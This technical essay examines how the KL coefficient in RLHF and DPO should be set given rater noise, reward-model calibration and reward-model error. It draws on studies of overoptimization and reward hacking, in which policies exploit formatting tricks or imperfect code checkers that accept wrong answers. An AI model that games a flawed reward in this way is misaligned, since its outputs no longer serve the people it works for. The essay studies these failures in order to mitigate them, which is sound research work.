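Keeping κ fixed requires knowing s, which we can't infer from comparisons. Researchers who model choices between several options have long had the same problem. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* treats utility as a weighted sum of an option's features. Choices identify only the product of each weight and the rationality coefficient b, so researchers usually set b to 1 and estimate the weights. Bierlaire adds that the scale still exists even though nobody can identify it, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a specific context.

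Say an RLHF developer has found by trial and error that a KL coefficient of λ = 0.5 works well, and then hires raters who are twice as noisy. If 0.5 worked because it set the right trade-off between KL and quality points, the new λ should be 0.25. If it worked because it gave the right weight to the raters' odds, λ should stay at 0.5. The comparisons are consistent with both explanations. If both groups rate the same pairs and share a standard of quality, the developer can infer the ratio of their noise scales from the votes, but not the size of either scale.

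Reward models learn only from differences between scores, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging them by their accuracy and calibration on held-out pairs and by their downstream behaviour, instead of treating their scores as absolute utilities.

Matching avoids the identification problem, because setting λ = 1 makes κ equal to s even when s is unknown. One could object that every coefficient matches some hypothetical raters, since one can always absorb the coefficient into the reward, as Korbak and colleagues do.

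The real raters voted 70 to 30, which rules out the imaginary ones. The reward in Korbak and colleagues' example can be checked in a similar way. If the reward r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then e^r is that probability, which one can check. Setting λ to 2 would treat a text with an 81% chance of being inoffensive as if the chance were 90%, the square root of 0.81.

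### The ratio inside DPO's coefficient

Kruzhilov works out what this means for DPO. With κ, s and λ in place of Kruzhilov's λ, s_a and β, the derivation runs as follows:

1. Raters prefer answer 1 with probability sigmoid((u₁ − u₂)/s).
2. In the policy that maximises average utility minus κ times the KL divergence, the log-odds of answer 1 over answer 2 have moved from the reference model by Δ = (u₁ − u₂)/κ. Hence u₁ − u₂ = κΔ.
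3. Substituting this into the first step gives sigmoid(κΔ/s). DPO's formula is sigmoid(λΔ), so λ = κ/s.

The same ratio appears if the raters' errors are Gaussian, with the cumulative normal curve in place of the sigmoid. The usual derivation doesn't show the ratio because it fixes the noise at 1 from the start. For example, *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a Bradley-Terry model that has no noise parameter and adds a free KL coefficient afterwards. That coefficient then has to account for both the rater noise and the strength of the KL penalty.

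Developers often choose DPO's coefficient by training at several values and keeping the best model. Suppose 0.1 wins. Perhaps departures from the reference model are cheap, with κ at 0.2 points and s at 2. Or perhaps κ is 2 points and the raters are far noisier than anyone thought, with s at 20. Kruzhilov's conclusion is that the sweep can't distinguish these cases, and that doing so takes an external normalisation or additional information. (Changing the coefficient also changes the effective size of the training steps, which makes such sweeps harder still to interpret.)

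The comparisons also don't determine λ, because they fix only the product λΔ. A sufficiently flexible policy can reach the same loss at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1 by making Δ ten times as large.

### What agreement rates measure

Agreement between raters looks like a direct measure of their noise. If two raters judge a pair independently and each picks the better answer with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

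A = p² + (1 − p)², so p = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

The corresponding gap in log-odds reward is ln(p/(1 − p)).

Two early RLHF projects published the figures needed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports agreement among the contractors who produced its training data and among a separate group. OpenAI screened only the first group with a test. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compares the judgments of Anthropic researchers with those of the crowdworkers they hired.

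| Raters | Agreement | Accuracy p | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, screened contractors | 72.6% | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI, unscreened contractors | 77.3% | 0.87 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 0.75 | 1.1 |

The conversion is rough. OpenAI's margin of error of 1.5 points on the first figure gives gaps from about 1.5 to 1.7. The Anthropic figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample. It also measures agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, who may not be equally accurate. If their accuracies are p and q, then 2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers were right only 66% of the time, and the crowdworkers' typical gap was 0.7 instead of 1.1.

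A larger problem is that the agreement rate is an average over pairs, so we can't infer the gap for any particular pair from it. Agreement would be 72.6% if every pair had a gap of 1.6, but also if half the pairs were toss-ups and the other half had a gap of 3.7, where raters pick the better answer 98% of the time.

Even on a single pair, agreement measures the ratio u/s, so it rises when raters are more careful and also when the answers are further apart in quality. OpenAI's unscreened contractors agreed with one another more often than the screened ones, which may be because they judged more consistently or because they saw easier pairs. The Anthropic team found that its reward models became less accurate when both answers scored highly, partly because two good answers tend to have similar scores. Agreement may therefore fall as a model improves, even if the raters are just as careful.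 The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent, but raters who share a prejudice will agree without being right.

Asking more raters about the same pair doesn't separate u from s, because it only measures their ratio more precisely. A quantity with a known value in utility units would separate them, and money is the obvious candidate. Suppose raters who split 70 to 30 for answer 1 split evenly once choosing answer 2 earns them a one-dollar bonus. The quality gap is then worth a dollar, and since the gap divided by s is 0.85, s is about $1.18. This works only if raters value the bonus and the answer's quality on the same scale, which is doubtful when the answer is for somebody else.

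*ResponseRank* (2025) infers how strongly people prefer one answer from cheaper signals, namely response times, agreement between annotators, and ratings of strength. It assumes that a signal such as response time tracks the strength of preference only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator, and it uses only the order of the signals within each group. This order can show that one preference is stronger than another, which helps train a reward model, but it doesn't supply a unit for measuring strength. Anthropic's interface also let crowdworkers say how strong their preference was, but the training gave equal weight to all the comparisons it kept.

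### When the reward loses its log-odds scale

The objection depends on the reward being u/s. If something rescales the reward after the raters vote but before reinforcement learning, the reward may no longer reflect the noise, or may reflect it to the wrong degree. An advocate of matching can reply that such rescaling happens all the time.

Whitening is the clearest case. It means subtracting the reward's average over the data set and dividing by its standard deviation, which helps to keep training stable. The subtraction does no harm, because only differences between answers to the same prompt matter. The InstructGPT team shifted its rewards in this way, so that demonstrations written by people scored zero on average, and left the scale alone. The division is different. If utility has a standard deviation of σ across the data, the log-odds reward has one of σ/s, and dividing one by the other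 gives

(u/s)/(σ/s) = u/σ.

The noise scale has cancelled. (This leaves out the arbitrary constants for each prompt, which add an arbitrary amount to the standard deviation.)

Suppose σ is 4 points and s is 2, so the log-odds reward has a standard deviation of 2. A coefficient of 0.5 on the whitened reward is then equivalent to λ = 1. If the raters get tired and s doubles to 4, the whitened reward and the policy stay the same. The policy still gives answer 1 in 70% of cases, although the raters now split 60 to 40. To match that split, the developer has to double the coefficient. Because a fixed coefficient ignores rater noise after whitening, raising it in proportion to the noise counts the noise only once. In terms of the earlier table, whitening keeps κ constant even if the developer didn't intend it to.

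Rescaling also makes published coefficients hard to compare. If the log-odds rewards of Ziegler and colleagues had a standard deviation of 2 before rescaling, their coefficient of 0.03 was equivalent to λ = 0.06. If the standard deviation was 5, it was equivalent to λ = 0.15. Some algorithms rescale rewards separately for each prompt, which also distorts the prompts' relative weights.

Overconfident reward models also break the link. Most pairs receive a single vote, so only votes on similar pairs keep the reward gaps from growing without limit. A large network can remove this restraint by memorising individual pairs. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and nine answers yield 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs into one dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing all the pairs from each ranking together solved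 the problem. Yang and colleagues cite a result by Fisch and colleagues that DPO's implicit rewards also overfit and tend towards infinity.

If the reward model overfits, the gaps between its rewards may not shrink as raters get noisier, and the objection depends on that shrinkage to account for the noise. A model that has memorised the votes gives a mistaken vote as large a gap as a sound one, and noisier raters give it more mistakes to memorise.

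Stopping the reward model's training too early has the opposite effect, because the gaps start small and widen as the model learns. If training ends when the gap on the 70 to 30 pair has reached 0.42, the model predicts 60 to 40, and a coefficient of 1 acts like λ = 2. *SWE-RM* (2025), which trains reward models for software-engineering agents, analyses a related case where the reward is a predicted probability of success. There, any systematic difference between predicted and actual success rates biases the policy's updates.

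### Checking predictions against held-out votes

Developers can detect and often correct these distortions by comparing the reward model's predictions with votes it has not seen. Suppose the model predicts a probability of about 85% that raters will prefer one answer in each of 1,000 held-out pairs, but they prefer it in only 700. The predicted gap in log-odds is 1.73 and the real one is 0.85, so the scores are about twice too large. Developers can restore the log-odds scale by halving all the scores, or they can keep the scores and double the KL coefficient to get the same effect.

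The Anthropic team plotted this comparison in 2022. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. With such models, a coefficient of 1 is close to λ = 1, so the scale doesn't have to be wrong. The team also converted scores into Elo points, the chess rating scale, at 174 points per unit of reward. This factor, 400/ln 10, is correct only for a reward in log-odds units.

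A common summary is the expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* (2026) computes by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the absolute differences between predicted and observed rates, weighted by bin size. The bin in the example would contribute a difference of 15 points. The expected calibration error alone isn't enough to set a coefficient, because predicting 70% when the observed rate is 85% gives the same error as predicting 85% when the observed rate is 70%, and the two need opposite corrections.

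*WildReward* (2026) fits this correction by modeling confidence as sigmoid(a × score difference + c). It estimates a and c on half of the test pairs and finds an expected calibration error of 2.76% on the other half. Multiplying the scores by a, or equivalently setting the KL coefficient to 1/a, gives λ = 1. The constant c should be zero, because it would add a bonus for whichever answer comes first. Entering every pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* does, makes it zero. The same fit undoes whitening. If the reward was well calibrated before whitening, a equals the standard deviation by which the developer divided.

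Measuring a reward model's accuracy does not show whether it is calibrated. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the model's ranking of each pair unchanged, and so its accuracy, but ruins its calibration. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and benchmark accuracy among RLHF reward models. It also proves that a model can be calibrated on smaller sets of options without being calibrated on full rankings. A reward that is calibrated on pairs may therefore still give the wrong odds for a choice from a large set of options, and the best argument for λ = 1 relies on those odds being right.

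The held-out votes must also be individual votes by the same kind of raters. Many test sets contain cleaned labels instead. If three raters vote on each 70 to 30 pair and the test set records only the majority, answer 1 wins 78% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.29. Calibrating to these labels makes the reward about 1.5 times too large, and a coefficient of 1 then acts like λ = 0.66. Filtering can have a similar effect. Anthropic left out comparisons where the rater expressed only the weakest preference, so good calibration on the remaining data is weak evidence of good calibration on close calls.

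Finally, calibration on held-out pairs tests the scores only on answers like those in the pairs. The Anthropic team trusted its scores to predict people's preferences within the range it had tested, but found significant failures when training pushed the policy towards much higher scores. Rescaling can't fix this, because multiplying all the scores by the same number still leaves the bad answers with the highest scores.

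## The view that the coefficient should follow reward-model error

A third view ties the KL coefficient to the error that remains in the learned reward, regardless of how noisy each vote is, because collecting more votes averages out their noise in the learned reward even though each vote stays as noisy as before.

If n raters vote on a pair and a share p prefers answer 1, the observed share has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The log-odds change 1/(p(1 − p)) times as fast as the share, so the standard error of the estimated gap is 1/√(np(1 − p)). For the pair on which raters split 70 to 30:

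| Votes | Estimated gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

Ten votes produce the wrong majority 5% of the time and a tie another 10%. After 1,000 votes the gap is twelve standard errors from zero, and nobody can doubt which answer raters prefer. Yet a matched policy that starts from even odds still gives the other answer 30% of the time. If the 300 dissenting votes were slips, the policy is reproducing mistakes that the developer has already identified. (Biases that raters share, or real differences of taste, don't average out in this way.)

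The same holds for more than two answers. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) restates a standard theorem that the fitted rewards converge to the true log-odds rewards as comparisons accumulate, provided the set of answers and the frequency of each comparison stay fixed.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose that if the reward were exact, the right KL coefficient in utility units would be κ₀. This is the price the developer puts on leaving the reference model for reasons unrelated to reward error, such as keeping the text coherent. The best coefficient for an inexact reward follows in five steps:

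1. Let the utilities u of the reference model's answers to a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance var(true). The learned score, in utility units, is û = u + e, where e is an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and variance var(error).
2. By Bayes' rule, the density of u given û is proportional to exp(−u²/(2 var(true)) − (û − u)²/(2 var(error))).
3. The exponent is quadratic in u, so this density is Gaussian too, and its mean is where the exponent peaks. Setting the slope to zero gives u/var(true) = (û − u)/var(error), and hence u = ρû, where ρ = var(true)/(var(true) + var(error)).
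4. The developer's best estimate of the average utility of a policy π is therefore ρ Σ π(y)û(y), and the objective is to maximise ρ Σ π(y)û(y) − κ₀ KL(π, π₀).
5. Dividing by ρ leaves the best policy unchanged and gives Σ π(y)û(y) − (κ₀/ρ) KL(π, π₀).

The best coefficient on the learned score is thus κ₀/ρ, where ρ is the reliability of the score. If ρ is 0.8, an answer that scores 2 points above average is probably only 1.6 points better than average, and the developer should raise the coefficient by a quarter to compensate.

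Rater noise enters through var(error). When two answers are close in quality, votes split nearly evenly and p(1 − p) is about 1/4, so n votes estimate the log-odds gap with a variance of about 4/n. In utility units this is 4s²/n. The gap is a difference between two scores, so each score carries half of that variance, or 2s²/n. Since 1/ρ = 1 + var(error)/var(true), the best coefficient is about

κ = κ₀(1 + 2s²/(n var(true))).

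With var(true) = 1, this gives:

| Rater noise scale | 10 votes per pair | 100 votes per pair |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 1.20 κ₀ | 1.02 κ₀ |
| s = 2 | 1.80 κ₀ | 1.08 κ₀ |

Matching would double the coefficient between the two rows in both columns. When the coefficient follows reward-model error instead, doubling the noise raises it by 50% with ten votes and by 6% with a hundred. The raters' temperature affects the coefficient only through s²/n, so quadrupling the number of votes offsets a doubling of the noise, and with enough votes the coefficient returns to κ₀ for any group of raters.

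The numbers for s = 1 are a little too low. At that value, two typical answers are 1.4 points apart, so raters split about 80 to 20 and the error variance is some 60% larger than the approximation. The figure of 1.20 should therefore be nearer 1.3. Another problem is that n is hard to count. Raters usually vote only once on each pair, so n stands for the number of votes on similar pairs that the reward model effectively pools.

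Developers who apply the coefficient to the log-odds reward need λ = κ/s, which is

λ = κ₀/s + 2κ₀s/(n var(true)).

As raters get noisier, the first term falls and the second rises. With κ₀ = 1, var(true) = 1 and ten votes per pair, the best λ is 1.2 at s = 1, 0.9 at s = 2, 1.05 at s = 4 and 1.73 at s = 8. So the earlier argument for lowering λ when raters get noisier holds only while comparisons are plentiful. Doubling λ whenever s doubles is nearly right when the votes are close to pure noise, although it looked like counting the noise twice.

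An experiment with simulated raters is roughly consistent with a correction in s². *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that in a small gridworld, raising the raters' temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, which increases s² by 21%, made no difference to the trained agent, while doubling it, which increases s² by 300%, made the agent worse. This shows that noise does harm when comparisons are limited. But the experiment tested a method for repairing a hand-written reward and never varied a KL coefficient, so it doesn't show how the coefficient should respond to noise.

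### Error that differs between answers

The Gaussian result has the awkward consequence that a developer with an unreliable reward may need no penalty. If the developer cares only about utility and has no other reason to stay close to the reference model, κ₀ is zero, and so is κ₀/ρ. The best policy then always gives the answer with the highest score. Uniform error multiplies every score by ρ, which makes the developer less optimistic about the result but doesn't change which answer scores highest.

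Error that varies between answers does change which answer to prefer. Suppose var(true) is 1. Answer A scores 3 points, but it is unlike anything in the comparison data and its error variance is 4, so its reliability is 0.2 and its expected utility is 0.6. Answer B scores 1.5 points with an error variance of 0.25, so its reliability is 0.8 and its expected utility is 1.2. B is the better choice, but training on the raw scores multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(1.5/κ), which is above 1 for every value of the coefficient κ.

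Zhu and colleagues give a more extreme example with three answers, whose true log-odds rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The third answer wins that one vote with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. If it wins, the best fit puts its reward infinitely far above the others, a gap that no finite KL coefficient can offset. Zhu and colleagues instead propose changing how the reward model is trained. After each pass over the data, they replace the recorded votes with a blend of the votes and the model's predictions, so that rarely compared answers have little influence.

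A KL penalty can still help, because the reference model's probabilities give some information about how reliable the reward model's scores are. Raters mostly see answers written by the reference model or a similar model, so the reward model has the least training data on answers the reference model rarely gives. If A is a hundred times less likely than B under the reference model, A's score must be 4.6κ points higher than B's for the policy to give the two equally often. In the example, the policy gives B more often as long as κ is above 0.33. The penalty is a crude substitute for an error estimate, and it works only to the extent that the reward model's errors are larger for rarer answers.

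The harm that reward-model error can do depends on which answers the policy gives. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between a policy's average learned reward and its average true reward by the product of the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution and a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is the square root of the average squared ratio between the policy's probabilities and those of the training distribution. If the two distributions are the same, the coefficient is 1. If the policy gives only answers from one 1% of the training distribution, the ratio is 100 on that 1% and zero elsewhere, so the coefficient is √(0.01 × 100²) = 10. A reward model with a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could then be wrong by an average of 0.5 on the policy's answers. This worst case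 occurs only if the errors are concentrated in the answers the policy favours, but optimisation pushes the policy towards answers with large positive errors because those errors raise their scores.

The reliability ρ is therefore not a fixed property of the reward model. A smaller coefficient lets the policy move further from the data, where ρ is lower, and a lower ρ would call for a larger coefficient. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers some evidence that the path the policy takes during training also matters. One procedure divides the initial coefficient by 2 in the second round of training, by 3 in the third, and so on. Another keeps the coefficient fixed and makes the current policy the new reference model after each round. If every round reached its optimum, the two procedures would produce the same policies.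 In practice, shrinking the coefficient did better than keeping it fixed without resets, but resetting the reference did better still. The paper's explanation is that resetting keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was found to be good in the previous round.

Rare, large errors are a further problem, even if they are scattered at random. Suppose utilities have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly but gives the remaining one 6 extra points, say because of a formatting trick. The error variance is only 0.036, so the reliability is 97% and the formula raises the coefficient by less than 4%. Selecting for high scores nevertheless goes wrong quickly:

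| Answers scoring above | Average true utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 |

Hardly any honest answers score above 4, so almost every answer that does got its score through the trick. A developer who measured the reward model's average error would not detect this. The right response is to stop optimising at a score of about 2, but ρ contains no information about where that point is.

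### Overoptimization

The table shows the same pattern as a well-known experimental result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers from GPT-3 models, then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell, a decline called overoptimization.

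The gold score followed d(a − c·d) when the policy picked the best of n sampled answers, and d(a − c·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and a and c are fitted constants. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2c). The researchers fitted it on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. Proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

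The labels in this experiment had no noise, because the answer with the higher gold score always won. Matching sets κ = s, so it would have recommended no penalty in a setting where unlimited optimisation did clear harm. This is the strongest evidence for tying the coefficient to reward-model error instead. It also counts against the s²/n formula, which likewise gives no correction when s is zero. The proxies' errors came from having too little data and too small a network to learn the gold model's judgments, and vote noise is only one contributor to var(error).

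The Gaussian model also conflicts with experimental results. Gao and colleagues derive the same ratio ρ and point out that, under this model, the true reward must always rise with the proxy reward, only more slowly. They saw the true reward fall, so either the errors were not Gaussian or something other than independent noise affected the result. They also found that a KL penalty made little difference to the gold score at any given KL divergence. The penalty acted much like stopping the training early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

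Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, asked whether a reward model's accuracy could predict overoptimisation. In the Gaussian case it would, with an accuracy of 75% against the true ranking corresponding to ρ = 0.5, which doubles the coefficient, and 90% corresponding to ρ = 0.9, which raises it by about a tenth. To test this, they trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the truth for the other nine. Accuracy predicted how well the optimised policies performed, with rank correlations of 0.75 for picking the best of n answers and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies with similar accuracy behaved very differently. When one model was treated as the truth, the true reward hardly fell as optimisation continued, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

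The expected calibration error was almost useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. This is only weak evidence against using calibration to set λ, because picking the top-scoring answer ignores the scale of the scores. Wen and colleagues also ran their main reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty, so there was no coefficient that better calibration could have improved. Still, the result means that a developer can have the scale exactly right and overoptimize anyway.

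### How the coefficient should change with more data

Everyone who ties the coefficient to reward-model error agrees that more comparisons should allow a smaller one. They disagree about how much smaller.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for a coefficient of 1/√N, where N is the total number of comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons the coefficient is 0.01, and with a million it is 0.001. The guarantee limits how far the trained policy can fall short of any competing policy. This limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and grows with the square of a coverage coefficient, which is higher when the comparisons cover the competing policy's answers less well.

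This is safe because their algorithm also chooses the reward adversarially, not because of the KL penalty. Among rewards that fit the votes reasonably well, training uses one that is unfavourable to the current policy, so a high score that rests on thin evidence brings no benefit. Liu and colleagues state that the KL term in DPO alone is not enough, and give an example with three answers, a, b and c, and a single vote for a over b. DPO can fit this vote perfectly by never giving b, and its loss is then the same whether the policy gives a or c. The policy might give c half the time, although c is the worst of the three and appears nowhere in the data. In practice, their method adds a second term to the DPO loss that rewards imitating good answers, such as the ones raters chose.

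Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, fix the coefficient λ and work out how many comparisons it takes to come within ε of the best possible reward minus penalty. A method that collects data in two stages needs a number of the order of the larger of D²/λ² and 1/(λε), multiplied by a measure of the reward model's complexity. D describes how much larger the reward model's error on any one answer can be than its typical error on the reference model's answers. Without a penalty, the usual requirement is of the order of 1/ε², so the penalty greatly reduces the data needed for high precision. Solving the first term for λ implies that N comparisons support a coefficient no smaller than roughly D/√N. This is the same rate as in Liu and colleagues' theorem, and poor coverage raises the coefficient in proportion to D.

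In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a much slower rate, in which the KL divergence the developer should allow grows like the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. They model an answer's reward as an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about any others. If a share p of the compared answers is relevant to a new prompt, the best a policy can do is find the best of about 2pM candidates, and the expected maximum of that many draws grows like σ√(2 log(2pM)). Separately, a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). The gain is therefore limited by the smaller of K and log(2pM), so letting K rise above log(2pM) adds no further gain and risks overoptimization.

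For Gaussian rewards the optimal policy has a KL divergence of σ²/(2κ²), so a budget of log(pM) translates into a coefficient of σ/√(2 log(pM)). The three rules then compare as follows when a developer goes from 1,000 comparisons to a million, with p set to 1:

| Source of the rule | KL coefficient | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian reliability | κ₀(1 + 2s²/(n var(true))) | Falls towards κ₀ |
| Liu and colleagues | 1/√N | Falls by a factor of 32 |
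| Aouad and colleagues | σ/√(2 log(pM)) | Falls by a factor of 1.4 |

The last two differ so widely because they make different assumptions about generalisation. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a comparison gives information only about the two answers in it. Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to a family of limited complexity, so each comparison also narrows down the rewards of answers nobody has rated. Real reward models are somewhere in between, and neither theorem gives a number that a developer could use directly.

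Rater noise hardly matters in the logarithmic rule. Aouad and colleagues prove that with Bradley-Terry votes, the noise scale changes only a constant in the guaranteed gain, and even that effect disappears as the data and the KL budget grow. Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In one version, they drew the votes at random from the judge's Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The best achievable true reward still grew with the square root of log M. The fit was slightly looser than with clean labels, and they suspect the noise takes more comparisons to average out.

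These experiments support the general shape better than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, and log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M did slightly better. The data do rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. They also confirm that a third of the labels can be wrong without changing how the peak grows with data, which is hard to reconcile with a coefficient that depends on s alone.

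### Training on automatically checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human raters with a program that checks a mathematical answer against a known solution or runs code against tests. Several recipes for training reasoning models this way drop the KL penalty. This looks like a natural experiment for the view that the coefficient should follow reward-model error, since an exact checker has no error to guard against.

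*DAPO* (2025), an open-source recipe, gives a different reason for dropping the penalty. A model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway, so the recipe's developers consider the penalty unnecessary. The recipe addresses reward error separately. Because policies exploit learned reward models, it avoids them and gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that others who drop the penalty call it too conservative for long reasoning, but that the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, a prominent 2025 reasoning model, kept it.

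In the formula κ₀/ρ, this argument concerns κ₀. Improving the reward can lower the coefficient to κ₀ but not below it, so a developer who removes the penalty must also believe that moving away from the reference model does no harm. That is more plausible for a mathematics problem, where any correct solution will do, than for a conversation, where the penalty also protects style and variety.

The practice also doesn't favor this view over matching. An exact checker is a rater with no noise, so matching sets κ = s = 0 and drops the penalty too. A policy can also be almost always correct with κ above zero. If the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy at κ = 0.1 is correct in 99.98% of cases. As κ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers. *Language Models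 Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that this restricted model is an optimal solution to the problem without a penalty, but it is one of many. If the reference model gives three correct solutions with probabilities of 10%, 6% and 4%, the restricted model gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Without a penalty, a policy that always gives the first one earns the same reward.

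The case for going without a penalty weakens further when the checker makes mistakes. For example, code can pass the available tests but fail on inputs they don't cover. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training against a checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. They derive the conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls, and observe this in a language model. This can create a feedback loop, because accepted wrong answers contribute more to each training update as they make up more of the rewarded answers.

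A KL penalty limits this in one respect. Correct answers and accepted errors earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps them in the same ratio as the reference model. If the reference model is correct 15% of the time and gives accepted errors 5% of the time, the optimal policy with a very small coefficient is correct 75% of the time and gives accepted errors 25% of the time. With no penalty, the ratio can change, and a policy that gives only accepted errors would also earn full reward. But the penalty can't improve on the reference model's ratio at any coefficient. Moya and colleagues prove that no method that relies only on the checker's verdicts and the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers, and they note that this includes regularisation. Their correction uses audits, in which someone determines whether each answer in a sample of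 accepted answers is correct. In their language-model experiment, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and raised correctness.

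## What a split vote means: slips, disagreement or shared bias

A 70 to 30 split can arise in very different ways, and the best policy depends on how it arose.

Suppose answer 1 is better by every rater's own standard, but each rater mistakenly picks answer 2 30% of the time through haste or misreading. Nobody prefers answer 2, so on quality alone the policy should always give answer 1.

Suppose 70% of people consistently want answer 1 and 30% consistently want answer 2, and each person gains 1 point from the answer they want and nothing from the other. Always giving answer 1 scores 0.7 points on average, while a 70 to 30 mixture scores only 0.58 (0.7² + 0.3²), so the mixture would have to be justified by fairness or variety. A compromise answer worth 0.8 to everybody would beat both, and personalization, which gives each person the answer they want, would score 1.

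Finally, 70% of raters may prefer answer 1 because they share a bias, even though answer 2 is better. Horter and colleagues give the example of the Linda problem, a classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. After reading about a politically active woman called Linda, most people judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true. In this case, the policy should always give the minority's answer.

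Counting votes can't separate these cases. If each vote comes from a new rater, it goes to answer 1 with probability 0.7 in all of them, and a million votes would fit each explanation equally well. Other kinds of data can help:

| | Slips | Disagreement | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Always answer 1 | Mixture, compromise or personalization | Always answer 2 |
| Same rater votes again | Same choice 58% of the time | Same choice | Same choice |
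| Raters deliberate | Votes move to answer 1 | Split remains | Votes move to answer 2, if raters notice the bias |
| Similar questions with known answers | Majority is right | Both groups do well | Majority is wrong |

Having raters vote again on the same comparison exposes slips but doesn't distinguish disagreement from bias, because a biased rater can be consistent. Deliberation can help tell the two apart, though people in a group may also change their votes to fit in. Questions with known answers give the clearest evidence of bias, but they are more common for facts and arithmetic than for tone or tact.

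Real splits probably mix these causes, and having raters vote twice can partly separate them. Let q be the probability that a given rater picks answer 1, with an average of 0.7 across raters. Two different raters agree 58% of the time however q varies. One rater who votes twice, without remembering the first vote, makes the same choice with probability q² + (1 − q)², which averages 0.58 + 2 var(q) across raters. This average is 58% if everyone slips at the same rate and 100% if everyone has a fixed view. An average of 79% would mean that lasting differences between raters account for half the variance in votes.

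### How consistent raters are

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries. Ten of them returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

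If a rater's two votes are independent, 68% self-agreement means the rater picks their usual answer 80% of the time. For slight preferences, self-agreement was 58.6%, which corresponds to a split of about 70 to 30 within a single rater's votes. Differences between people can't explain these reversals, and neither can ignorance of what the user wanted, since the raters were the users. However, the sample included only 29 slight preferences, and a second vote of "about the same" apparently counted as a change.

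Raters may be steadier when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were and later rated the same pairs again in reverse order. They repeated their exact score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Repeating an exact score on a scale with several points is harder than choosing the same side of a pair twice.

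Raters can change their answers without making a slip. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who have no view but answer anyway from people who construct a view on the spot from the considerations that come to mind. They accept that training on a real but weak preference can be defensible, and someone who picks answer 1 in 75% of contexts may have one. They would exclude or downweight votes with no view behind them. Telling the two groups apart requires repeating and rewording questions, and even this doesn't reveal when raters each consistently interpret "helpful" in a different way.

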